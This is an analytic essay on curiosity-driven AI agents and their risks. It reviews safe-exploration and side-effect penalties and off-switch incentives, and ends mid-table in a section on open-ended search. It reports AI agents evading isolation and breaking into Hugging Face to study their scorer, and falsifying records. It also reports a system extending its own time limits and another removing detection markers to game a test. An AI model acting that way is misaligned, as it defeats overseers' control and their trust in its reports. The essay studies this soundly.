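In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) found a simple way to estimate from experience whether an action can be undone. They show a neural network two observations from the same run, in random order, and train it to guess which came first, so nobody has to label any examples. A door can be opened and closed repeatedly, so the network can do no better than chance at ordering an open door and a closed one. A cup is always whole before it is broken, so the network learns to order that pair with confidence. If the network can easily order the observations from before and after an action, the action is probably irreversible.

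While it explores, an agent can subtract a penalty for actions it estimates to be irreversible, or refuse to take them. In simple test environments, agents that used this estimate learned to avoid failure and side effects completely, even without seeing the task's reward. The penalty also helped in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player who pushes a box into a corner can never get it out.

The network learns the order in which things usually happen, even when another order is possible. If a robot always washes the plates before the glasses, the network will learn this order too, although nothing prevents the reverse. A more serious problem is that the network needs examples of cups breaking before it can learn that breaking is permanent. Someone must supply them from a simulator or old records, and the network may treat an irreversible action as safe if it resembles nothing in the data.

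*Leave No Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2018) trains a second policy to return the robot to its starting situation. While the first policy tries out the task, the second keeps estimating its chances of getting the robot back, and takes over if they drop too low. In simulated tasks, this greatly reduced the number of manual resets but didn't eliminate them. The second policy needs practice before its estimates are reliable. It also restores only what its designers count as part of the starting situation, so a robot could trample a flower bed, return to its charging station and still count as reset.

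*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) applies a similar idea to control systems. Its agent reduces its uncertainty only where that could improve its task performance, and returns to a set of known safe states when it finds nowhere informative to go. This limits both how much the agent explores and how it explores.

None of this removes the incentive to gather resources, which an agent can often do reversibly, for example by taking money that could later be returned.

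### Penalties for lost options

A penalty can measure how much the agent changes what is possible afterwards, instead of asking whether a single action can be undone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, subtract

$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \max\bigl\{R(s';x) - R(s;x),\ 0\bigr\}$$

from the agent's reward. Here $s$ is the current state, $s'$ is the state the agent would be in if it had done nothing, and $R(s;x)$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how easily the agent could get from $s$ to another state $x$. The sum covers all $N$ states, so an action that puts a tenth of them out of reach costs 0.1. Comparing with inaction matters because a penalty for any change at all would give the agent a reason to stop other people from changing things.

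Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replace states with goals. They pick a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and penalise an action $a$ by how much it changes the agent's ability to achieve them:

$$\text{penalty}(s,a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\bigr|$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the most of goal $i$ that the agent could expect to achieve after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. Unlike relative reachability, which counts only losses, this penalty also counts gains, which makes it relevant to resources and shutdown.

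In the earlier off-switch example, an agent with ten unread bits could expect to read 6.51 of them if it left the switch alone and 9.00 if it disabled it. The designer now gives the agent one auxiliary goal, to read ten other bits. The agent could expect to read 9.0 of those if it disables the switch now, but at most 8.1 if it does nothing for one step, because it may be switched off before it can disable the switch at the next step. Disabling the switch now therefore brings a penalty of 0.9 times the weight the designer sets, and a weight above about 2.8 cancels the gain of 2.49 bits. A penalty for losses alone would be zero, because disabling the switch makes the agent more able.

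Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli reported the same contrast in a small gridworld with an off-switch. An agent with their penalty left the switch alone, while one with the relative reachability penalty disabled it. Turner and others later found that their penalty, with a single randomly generated auxiliary goal, also reduced side effects in SafeLife, a much larger game.

These experiments used agents with ordinary tasks. Curious agents are harder to design for, because the penalty has to be weighted against a curiosity bonus that changes during training. A weight that is right for familiar surroundings may be too low when the agent finds something very new. The penalty also counts only changes in what the agent itself could do. If the agent burned the only copy of someone's diary, and none of its auxiliary goals involved reading the diary, the penalty would be zero.

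### Curiosity under a safety limit

Many engineers leave the curiosity reward unchanged and limit the harm the agent may do. They assign a number to each harm, such as 1 for each collision, and set a limit $d$ on the expected total per episode. But the agent doesn't know in advance which actions lead to collisions.

In *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), the agent learns a model of its world that also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. That uncertainty is the agent's intrinsic reward, so the agent seeks situations it can't yet predict. But it may use only policies that stay within the budget even under the worst model that fits its data. As it learns, fewer models fit, the worst case gets milder, and it can prove more policies safe, so curiosity helps safety here. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent stops exploring and pursues its task.

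As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within its limit on unsafe behavior in every episode. They assume that the world changes smoothly, that the model's estimates of its own uncertainty are accurate, and that the agent starts with at least one safe policy. In tests with a simulated pendulum and a cart balancing a pole, the agent showed no unsafe behavior over ten episodes. A version that used its average prediction instead of the worst case exceeded the limits, as did an older curious agent with no safety constraints. The safe agent's caution lowered its final reward.

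The guarantee weakens when the agent sees through a camera and its model is a large neural network. A network with random initial weights can't predict what is dangerous, so As and colleagues let the agent collect data for 200,000 steps before they required it to be safe. This warm-up supplied less than 5 percent of all the data, but a robot could do a lot of damage in that many steps. Afterward, the agent still broke the limits occasionally, but far less often than earlier methods did. In three tasks with rare rewards, it did much better than an agent without curiosity and exceeded its limit only once.

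A later design replaces the warm-up with a cautious backup policy, which designers can train in a simulator or on old records. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, call their agent SOOPER. Before every action, it checks whether

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q_c(s_t, a_t) < d$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the cost so far, $Q_c$ is a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if it takes this action and then lets the backup policy take over, and $\gamma$ discounts later costs. Suppose the budget is 10 and the cost so far is 6. If the discounted estimate is 3, the agent may go ahead. If it is 5, the backup policy acts instead.

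Greater uncertainty in the model raises both the intrinsic reward for an action and its estimated cost, so the agent has more incentive to take the action but is less likely to be permitted to. The agent can try out forbidden actions in its learned model, where the simulation ends as soon as the backup policy would have to step in.

Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with three other methods on five simulated tasks in which the backup policy came from a world with slightly wrong physics. SOOPER stayed within the limits on all five throughout training, and no other method that stayed within them clearly outperformed it. They also trained it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres to a goal. In five repetitions, SOOPER stayed within the limit and ended with roughly twice the reward of the backup policy.

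This is the best evidence that a curious agent can learn in the physical world without causing damage, but the guarantee limits only the *expected* cost. If a wreck has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.05, an agent can wreck the car in one episode out of twenty and still meet its limit. Wendl and colleagues leave limits on particular states and learning in a single run without resets to future work, and an agent that can't repeat its experiments needs both.

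Learned limits can also be too permissive. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) points out that an agent that underestimates costs may explore unsafe regions too much. The paper's remedy uses the pseudo-count, which comes from curiosity research. The agent remembers high-cost regions it has visited and adds an "intrinsic cost" to situations that resemble them, which discourages it from entering them.

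Two other designs use the curiosity signal to make a system more cautious. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026), large prediction errors lower the threshold at which a safety system intervenes, instead of earning the driving agent a reward. If the threshold can range from 0.2 to 0.8, it is 0.8 on a familiar road and falls to 0.2 where the agent's predictions are worst. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does something similar for language models that generate several answers and pick the one with the highest score. It uses the error from random network distillation to penalise answers unlike anything in the training data, because a high score is least trustworthy for those answers. Both designs improve safety by not rewarding novelty, so they are of little help to a designer who wants an agent to discover things.

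A limit on harm also doesn't limit how long the agent explores. *Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks* (2026) notes that its agent could explore indefinitely within its safety limits and neglect its main objective.

The cost function determines which of the four dangers a limit addresses. A designer could include a cost for disabling an off-switch or acquiring a server, but most experiments count collisions and falls. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025), where a real robot teaches itself various skills, people define the safe states by hand. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) instead has the agent learn from human preferences, which comes closest to addressing the disregard for people. The paper also shows that this approach can be fragile, because the agent can discover skills contrary to human values if the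 weight on those preferences is negative instead of positive.

### Rewards that an agent can fill up

A satiable objective gives no more reward after a set amount. For example, a designer could reward an agent for the first 20 bits it learns and for nothing after that. Unlike a bonus that fades with experience, this cap works even in a world with endless new things to see.

In the off-switch example, a cap of three bits would be just low enough to keep the agent from disabling the switch, however much there was to read. A cap that resets every morning wouldn't have this effect, because the agent could expect an endless number of resets.

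The standard objection is that an agent may keep acting to make sure it has met its target. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. If using resources had no downside for it, it could keep using more to check that it has 32 and that each one meets the specification.

Suppose such an agent is 99 percent sure that it has succeeded, and values success at 1. Another round of checks and repairs would make it 99.9 percent sure, which is worth 0.009. The round after that would be worth 0.0009. If each round carries a penalty of 0.001, the agent will do one more and stop. With no penalty, it always has a reason to continue. The objection therefore holds for an agent with no penalty, but a small one answers it, provided the penalty accounts for what the checks take from other people.

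Curiosity is also easier to limit than paperclip production. An agent can always doubt whether 32 paperclips exist, because that is a fact about the outside world. Information gain is a change in the agent's own beliefs, so an agent with a reliable record of those changes knows when it has learned 20 bits. It might still guard the record against tampering, unless the designer rewards each bit once and never takes the reward back.

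Homeostatic rewards, which are modelled on hunger and thirst, are more complicated because the target has to stay met. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Integrating Reward Collection and Physiological Stability*, measure how far an animal's internal state is from its ideal and call this distance the drive, $D$. The reward at each step is the reduction in drive:

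$$r_t = D_t - D_{t+1}$$

A curiosity drive could be the gap between how much an agent has learned recently and how much it is supposed to learn. The gap reopens over time, so the agent becomes curious again.

Whether this agent resists shutdown depends on whether the designer pays for changes or for being on target. If it earns 1 for every step on target, shutdown costs it all those future payments, and it has a permanent reason to prevent it. If it earns the reduction in drive, its total future reward from time 0 is

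$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}D_t$$

Once the agent is on target, $D_0$ is zero and the rest can't be positive. If shutdown counts as zero, the agent loses nothing by being switched off, and may even prefer it if it expects to drift off target. Martin and colleagues described this kind of agent, which has negative rewards and seeks its own death. If the designer keeps counting the drive after shutdown, the agent again has a reason to resist. The objection therefore applies fully to some homeostatic agents and not at all to others, depending on accounting details that a designer might settle without thinking about shutdown.

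Little experimental evidence exists about satiable curiosity. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) gave language models simple tasks that required keeping a quantity near a target. The models often did well at first, then began to maximise the quantity as if there were no target. They were following written instructions, not a reward, so the result isn't direct evidence about agents trained on a capped bonus. But it suggests that stating a limit isn't enough to make a system pursue a limited goal.

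A cap also doesn't affect how the agent gets its reward. An agent that is allowed 20 bits of information might get them by looking through a telescope or by causing an explosion.

### Separating knowledge from action

The most radical proposal is to build a system that learns about the world without acting in it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls such a system a Scientist AI. One part generates theories that explain the available data. The other answers questions by weighing those theories and attaches a probability to each answer. Training rewards accurate explanations, not success at anything in the world.

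Such a system can still help to choose experiments. Suppose two theories are equally likely, and they predict different results for one experiment but the same result for another. The first experiment would provide one bit of information and the second none. The system can calculate this from its predictions without wanting either result, and people then decide what to do. Bengio and colleagues also want to use the system as a guardrail for ordinary agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if that probability was too high.

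If the separation holds, the design addresses all four dangers, because nothing in the system prefers one future to another. Bengio and colleagues worry that preferences could emerge anyway. Their safeguards include a training objective that doesn't depend on real-world outcomes, so the system can't score better by changing the world to fit its predictions. Their proposal is a research plan argued without equations, and it has less formal support than BoMAI and less experimental support than SOOPER.

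Critics made the main objection years earlier, about "tool AI" in general. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will outperform tools, partly because an agent can choose which data to collect. For example, suppose a material melts at one of a million possible temperatures. An experimenter who chooses each temperature to try can find the melting point in 20 tests by halving the range each time, while one who gets results for randomly picked temperatures would need something like a million.

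A Scientist AI can recover most of this advantage by recommending the most informative test, as long as someone carries it out. But if a laboratory always runs the top recommendation, or connects the system to a robot that does, the combination behaves like a knowledge-seeking agent. Any remaining safety then comes from people or guardrails that can reject a test. Bengio and colleagues hope their proposal will persuade developers and policymakers to favour safer paths, but warn that competitive pressure can make developers less cautious. Even with better mathematics, a laboratory in a race could drop the human check because it is slow.

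The guardrail also needs a separate criterion for harm, because a system that ranks experiments by information alone would put a harmful one first if it were the most informative.

### One irreversible experiment under each design

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, an agent runs a laboratory that holds the last section of an ancient ice core. Scanning the ice would provide 1 bit of information about the ancient atmosphere and leave the ice intact. Melting it to release the trapped gas would provide 6 bits. If the agent receives a bonus of 0.1 per bit and has no safeguards, it gains 0.5 more by melting the core than by scanning it. The agent can carry on with its work afterwards, but no one can study that ice again.

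| Design | What happens to the core | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mentee | A curator takes over and scans it | Mentee melts it later because it expects a better task reward |
| BoMAI | Nothing, unless the operator acts on its advice | BoMAI earns reward for a persuasive case for melting it |
| Learned reversibility | The agent refuses, since ice always came before water in its data | Its data came from a kitchen where water freezes again |
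| Relative reachability | The agent refuses if a fifth of all states need the core and the penalty's weight is above 2.5 | The weight is too low, or the states don't distinguish the core from other ice |
| Attainable utility preservation | The agent refuses if enough of its auxiliary goals need the core | None of the random goals involves the core |
| Safety limit | The agent refuses if destroying a sample costs 1 and the budget is 0.05 | The designer listed only damage to equipment |
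| Cap of 20 bits | The agent leaves it alone if the cap is already full | With 14 bits learned, melting it earns the full 6 |
| Scientist AI | People see both estimates and decide | They always approve the most informative experiment |

In most rows, the core survives because someone has told the system, directly or indirectly, that it matters, whether through the curator's habits, a cost function that mentions samples, or a person who reads the estimates. Learned reversibility is the main exception. It can protect the core even if nobody thought about the core beforehand, but it doesn't distinguish the core from an ice cube, and an agent that refuses every irreversible action can't do much chemistry.

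## Observations of information-seeking in capable language-model agents

Limits on curiosity matter only for agents that are curious, and nobody has established that the most capable agents now in use are. Many of these agents are language models that can run commands, use software tools and work on a task for hours or days. They sometimes search for information far beyond what their task requires. An agent that does this may be seeking information for its own sake or to raise its score, or it may just keep trying things because it was trained not to give up.

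### Why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated during cybersecurity tests found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) provides the most detailed outside evidence about why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works out what to do.

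Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, known as a flag, by exploiting one specified weakness in a program. Some of these tasks were impossible. The agents soon worked out the flags another way, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for it. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked. In fact, OpenAI's scorer didn't check how they had obtained the flags, so they could have got full marks by submitting them.

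Wijk and colleagues had AI agents tag the reasons given by the 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour for joining. One attacker could have several tags.

| Reason for joining | Attackers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
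| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

In the same analysis, about 60 percent of these agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 percent to find solutions or records.

The 44 agents tagged with opportunistic exploration seem the most curious. Wijk and colleagues write that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something interesting. One leading agent thought even the records of failed attempts might contain something new. Another decided to help a fellow agent partly "for the intellectual value", in the investigators' paraphrase. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, similarly thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do.

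However, an agent that has run out of ideas for passing a test also has good reason to look around without a plan. Curiosity does not easily explain several things the agents did. Some avoided learning the flag for their own task, and warned newcomers not to look at it, because they thought the scorer would disqualify any agent that had seen it too early. A pure knowledge-seeker would have no reason to avoid the flag, because information gain is never negative.

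The agent that coordinated much of the work on the scorer hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test. When other agents found no connection, it seems to have lost interest, although it had seen very little of what those systems held. This suggests that it wasn't seeking information for its own sake.

Other agents risked or ended their own runs in experiments whose results only their peers would see. One hesitated because it had a very large budget left, then agreed after reasoning that its own chance of passing was probably already near zero. It valued its remaining time for the chance to score rather than to learn. Another agent gave up an experiment on the scorer because it judged that the risk of spoiling its own result outweighed the benefit.

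These sacrifices don't fit a simple desire for a high score either, since the agents that made them expected nothing in return. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the unauthorised communication to training in which agents learned to work together, and also finds that agents adopted goals from one another. One agent had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

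### Persistence, and what training rewarded

OpenAI also blames persistence. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had solved. Those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. General curiosity wouldn't produce such a difference, because an agent with a solvable task has just as much to discover about its surroundings. Part of the difference may arise because agents that solve their task stop and have less time to explore. Agents that were allowed to reason more were also more likely to join the discussion.

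An agent that keeps trying to pass a test shows both persistence and the pursuit of a score, so the two are hard to separate. Researchers could more easily separate the pursuit of a score from curiosity by giving similar agents the same impossible tasks and truthfully telling half of them that the scorer checks only the flag. If the agents are pursuing a score, the informed half should submit the flag and stop. If they are curious about the scorer or about other companies' systems, some of that half should keep investigating. Neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators report such an experiment.

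The technical report OpenAI published alongside its post describes how the agents learned to probe their surroundings through ordinary task reward. The post doesn't mention a curiosity reward. During training, one agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but its interface offered no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment broadly, gained access it wasn't supposed to have, changed the time, and received reward for it. Such probing became more common over one of the training runs that contributed to the model behind most of the attack.

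An extrinsic reward can produce an agent that investigates everything it can access. Further training on similar tasks won't remove this behaviour if it keeps earning reward, and the same is true of a habit left over from an exploration bonus.

None of this rules out a curiosity reward at OpenAI, because the company removed some details of the main model's training from the investigators' report. Researchers elsewhere do train language models with what they call curiosity bonuses. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) describe one method that gives a bonus based on how low a probability the model assigns to its own response. They object that this rewards varied output and gives the model no reason to find out how the world responds to its actions.

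### The AI Scientist and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Automated research systems have also broken the limits that their developers set, on a much smaller scale. The AI Scientist uses language models to propose ideas in machine learning, run experiments and write papers about them. Lu and others at Sakana AI introduced it in 2024 and reported that when its experiments ran over their time limit, it sometimes edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In another run, it wrote code that kept relaunching itself until a person had to step in.

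Zhang and others presented the Darwin Gödel Machine in 2025. It repeatedly rewrites the program around a fixed language model and tests each new version. The researchers asked it to stop its agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect false claims.

Neither case is good evidence of curiosity. The AI Scientist did take more computing time, which is a resource, but it needed the time to finish its experiment. The runaway relaunching may have been an ordinary programming error. Removing the markers raised a score and left less information about what the agents had done.

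The AI Scientist and the Darwin Gödel Machine use existing language models without retraining them, so neither system gives its models a curiosity reward or otherwise trains them to seek novelty. Novelty does affect which ideas and programs the systems try. The AI Scientist has its model rate how novel its ideas are, and the Darwin Gödel Machine tends to pick versions with fewer descendants to modify next.

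AutoDiscovery is closer to the curious agents in theoretical work. As Amayuelas and colleagues describe it, the system prompts a language model for its degree of belief in a hypothesis before and after running an experiment on real data. The change in belief, which is similar to information gain, is the reward that guides the search for the next hypothesis. AutoDiscovery picks its own questions, but only about datasets that people supply, so it offers little evidence about whether curiosity would lead it to gather resources or evade shutdown.

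### What an agent's stated reasons can establish

Most of the direct evidence about motive in the Hugging Face case comes from what the agents wrote as they worked. There is some reason to think they were not inventing motives for an audience. They tried to falsify the record of their actions, but they wrote openly about cheating and made no apparent attempt to disguise their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, since such training would teach models to write whatever is rewarded.

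A model's stated reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. In 2025, Chen and others at Anthropic gave reasoning models questions that came with hints. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

The counts in the table are also less reliable because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, did the tagging, and the investigators had no time to check its work in detail. They found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. OpenAI allowed them to publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning, so many of the published statements are paraphrases.

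Even an accurate statement may fit several motives. An agent that writes that it wants to see the scorer's code hasn't said whether it would still want to if the code couldn't affect its result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 97 percent of score-seeking agents would mention the scorer, and that 80 percent of curious ones would too, because the scorer was the biggest unknown. If the two motives start out equally likely, a mention raises the probability of score-seeking to only 55 percent. If 50 percent of score-seeking agents but only 5 percent of curious ones would avoid looking at the flag, seeing an agent avoid it raises that probability to 91 percent. The reasons the agents gave are therefore weaker evidence than what they avoided and when they lost interest.

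### Measurements of curiosity in language models

Some researchers have tried to measure curiosity directly, and several found less of it than the Hugging Face attack might suggest. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), Engländer and colleagues planted complete solutions in the environments of three sets of tasks. In AppWorld, one of the sets, agents read documentation in over 90 percent of attempts stating that a command would return the full solution to their task, but they used the command in fewer than 7 percent.

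Engländer and colleagues conclude that the agents lack "environmental curiosity", the ability to recognise and investigate unexpected but relevant observations. The agents' tools, computing budget and training data all affected how curious they were. The setups that made agents most curious also performed best on the original tasks, which had no planted solutions, so a developer who only wants better performance has a reason to increase this kind of curiosity. But an agent trained not to cheat might also leave a planted solution alone, so the AppWorld figure may partly measure honesty.

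*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) compared people with language models in Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. It distinguished trying combinations with uncertain results from empowerment, which here meant seeking to open up further possibilities. It concluded that the models think too fast to explore effectively, but those models are now well over a year old.

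Other studies measure how curious a model sounds. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) examined four sets of conversations and classed only 17 to 28 percent of the models' questions as curiosity-oriented, meaning they brought out gaps in knowledge, assumptions or alternatives. In *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025) compared models' expressions of curiosity with questions that people in different countries had posted on Yahoo! Answers. Additional training narrowed the difference between models and people by up to half. A developer can make a model sound more curious, but a model that asks good questions in conversation won't necessarily look for answers when it can act.

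Curiosity is easier to observe in an agent with no task, because the agent can't be seeking information to help with one. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) describes agents that ran continuously with a lasting memory and no assignment. They settled into one of three patterns: building projects, investigating themselves methodically, or philosophising. At least the self-investigation resembles curiosity. None of the patterns consists of gathering resources or resisting shutdown, but the study began as open-ended observation and wasn't designed to test for either. A model may also behave this way because its training text contains many stories about machines that reflect on themselves.

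Amayuelas, Schmidhuber and colleagues propose a stricter standard. A curious agent must predict how its environment will respond, improve those predictions from what it observes, choose actions in order to improve them further, and retain what it learned after the current text has left its context. They argue that today's language-model agents generally don't meet this standard, because their networks stay fixed while they work, so they try varied actions without updating a model of their surroundings.

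A critic can answer that a language model does learn as it works, because each new observation in its context can improve its next prediction. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this may count as improving predictions, but say that the agent still doesn't choose its actions for that purpose and loses the improvement once the text is gone. The agents in the July incident complicate both points, since they designed experiments to learn about the scorer and left notes that outlasted their own runs.

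Their test for curiosity would address this complication. The tester offers an agent several actions that are about equally useful for its task and checks whether the agent prefers the most informative one. The tester then switches off the intrinsic signal and checks whether the preference disappears. The July incident can't serve as this test, because the agents believed the information would help them pass. Switching off the signal is also difficult with a commercial language model, because outsiders may not know whether the model has one. For systems that outsiders can't inspect, Amayuelas and colleagues recommend concluding only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, not that it is absent.

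## The dispute over open-ended search and self-improving research systems

A system can pursue novelty even if none of the agents inside it is curious. Open-ended search is a process built to keep producing new and learnable results, such as robots, programs, scientific papers or training tasks, with no fixed end goal. It selects which results to keep and build on by favoring novelty. The usual model is evolution, which has produced new kinds of organisms for billions of years without any organism needing to want this.

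The earlier arguments about off-switches and hoarding assume an agent that wants to learn. An agent produced by an open-ended search might want anything that helped it get selected, so the concern shifts to what the search will produce and whether anyone can steer it.

*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) describes POET, a system Clune helped build. POET starts with an easy obstacle course and a simulated robot that learns to cross it quickly. Once the robot does well enough, POET makes a slightly changed copy of the course, for example by widening a gap, and tests its existing robots there. It discards new courses that are too hard or too easy for them. A copy of the best robot then trains on the new course, while the original continues on the old one. Each robot has an ordinary extrinsic reward for speed, and the novelty comes from the continual addition of new courses.

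An older method, novelty search, ignores the task reward and keeps any solution that behaves differently from earlier ones. Clune imagines robots in a simulated San Francisco that get credit for reaching places no robot has visited. They would have to learn to climb stairs, open doors and pick locks. He doubts that novelty alone could reproduce what evolution did, because organisms also compete to perform well within each niche. Newer methods therefore look for the best solution of each kind, such as the fastest tall robot and the fastest short one.

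### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

Clune proposed using such methods to create general AI, meaning AI at least as smart as humans. Most researchers, he wrote, were inventing the building blocks of intelligence by hand and assuming that someone would eventually combine them. An AI-generating algorithm would instead learn as much as possible. One part would design the structure of the neural networks, another would design their learning rules, and a third would generate the environments they learn in. He expected the third part to be the hardest, and very few people had worked on it.

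He gave two reasons to think this could succeed. In computer vision and other fields, learned systems had replaced hand-designed ones once there was enough data and computing power. Evolution had also produced human intelligence from a simple procedure, though this took an enormous amount of computation.

The environment generator also needs a reward, and Clune only tentatively suggested one. An environment would count as useful if agents trained in earlier environments learned it faster than agents starting from scratch, but still had something to learn from it. These conditions exclude arbitrary puzzles and trivial ones. Neither requires the environments to be relevant to humans, and Clune listed how to keep them relevant as a major open question.

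An AI-generating algorithm does not have to be open-ended. It could be designed to stop once it passed the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse like a person. An open-ended search, meanwhile, might produce new music forever without producing general AI.

Clune thought his proposal was more dangerous than having people build AI piece by piece. Someone might add a last missing ingredient and start a runaway process without realising it until afterwards, although he considered this unlikely to happen soon. Environments built on ruthless competition might favour deceptive and violent agents. The resulting AI would also probably be harder to understand than one built by hand. He published anyway, partly because he thought society should know about the risk and partly because he found it hard to imagine that nobody would try the fastest route to general AI.

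### Why creativity and control pull apart

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) distinguish what the experimenter hopes for, what the search rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. The first two are close in ordinary machine learning, where someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the reward is only a guess about which conditions will lead to something good. Evolution, for example, produced human intelligence by rewarding survival and reproduction, without rewarding intelligence directly.

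They consider this indirectness the distinctive feature of safety in open-ended search. Like someone who regulates an economy or funds research, the experimenter sets conditions but doesn't choose the products. They compare a society that lets scientists study and publish anything with one where a central agency assigns every project. The open society will discover more, including better weapons, while the controlled one may hardly make progress. A rule that blocks a bad direction can also block the route to a good result that nobody foresaw.

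Ecoffet and colleagues also question whether agents should always pursue what the search rewarded. People use contraception and care about justice, and the researchers think that much of what is valuable in human life comes from our failure to maximise reproduction. Most safety research treats such a departure as a fault. People who approve of humanity's departure from evolution's incentives are endorsing their own values, whereas the designers of an open-ended system would be in evolution's place, with no assurance that they would approve of what their agents came to value.

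The evidence from biology is mixed. Breeders made foxes tame in about 30 generations, so people can sometimes reshape what an open-ended process has produced. But the cane toads imported to Australia did great ecological damage and failed to control the pest they were brought in for.

Ecoffet and colleagues propose experiments to test how predictable these searches are. Researchers could run one search for a while, split it into several copies with different random choices, and see how far the copies diverge. They could also train a controller to steer a search towards a chosen outcome by adjusting its rewards. In another test, a novelty search would have to find as many behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes a robot into a wall. Ecoffet and colleagues also want automated ways to interpret unfamiliar kinds of neural network. They offer few confident recommendations and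 leave open whether anyone can productively resolve the tension between creativity and control.

### Outputs that stay novel and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness from the point of view of an observer who studies a system's outputs in order and tries to predict later ones. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting output $T$ after studying the first $t$. The system is novel if there is always a harder output to come:

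$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

It is learnable if studying more outputs always helps:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)] \quad \text{whenever } t<t'<T$$

An open-ended system keeps producing novel output, and its earlier output helps predict what comes next. Television static doesn't qualify because it soon stops being novel. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels doesn't qualify either, because earlier channels don't help predict the next one.

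The Go program AlphaGo is open-ended from the viewpoint of expert players, because it kept finding moves they didn't expect and they played better after studying it. An observer who already knew perfect play would find nothing new in it. AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world, was open-ended for about a month of training before its new abilities began to level off. Hughes and colleagues argue that language models trained on a fixed collection of text aren't open-ended, because an observer who has modelled the text will eventually stop being surprised.

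"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" (Hughes et al., 2024) argues that any artificial superhuman intelligence must be open-ended, because it has to find solutions that no human could and that aren't in its training data. The claim depends partly on what "superhuman intelligence" means. A machine that outperformed people at every existing task and then stopped changing would be superhuman in an ordinary sense, but it would eventually produce nothing new. Even if a superhuman system must keep making discoveries, it doesn't follow that the system wants novelty, since a research team can keep making discoveries for money.

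Hughes and colleagues think researchers should work on safety and open-endedness together, and that nobody should build a powerful open-ended system unless people both understand and guide it. They suggest borrowing methods for safe exploration, including penalties for closing off options. They think the system should teach its observers about what it makes and alert them to unexpected results that may matter, and that institutions should be ready to change their rules quickly. Because components that are safe separately might interact badly, they also want people to monitor the combined system and respond to new failures.

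### The argument for putting safety first

In *Position*, a paper that first appeared in 2025, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue that safety must come before the deployment of open-ended AI agents. They adopt the observer-based definition and list seven risks, along with many possible remedies.

| Risk | Why they expect it | One proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
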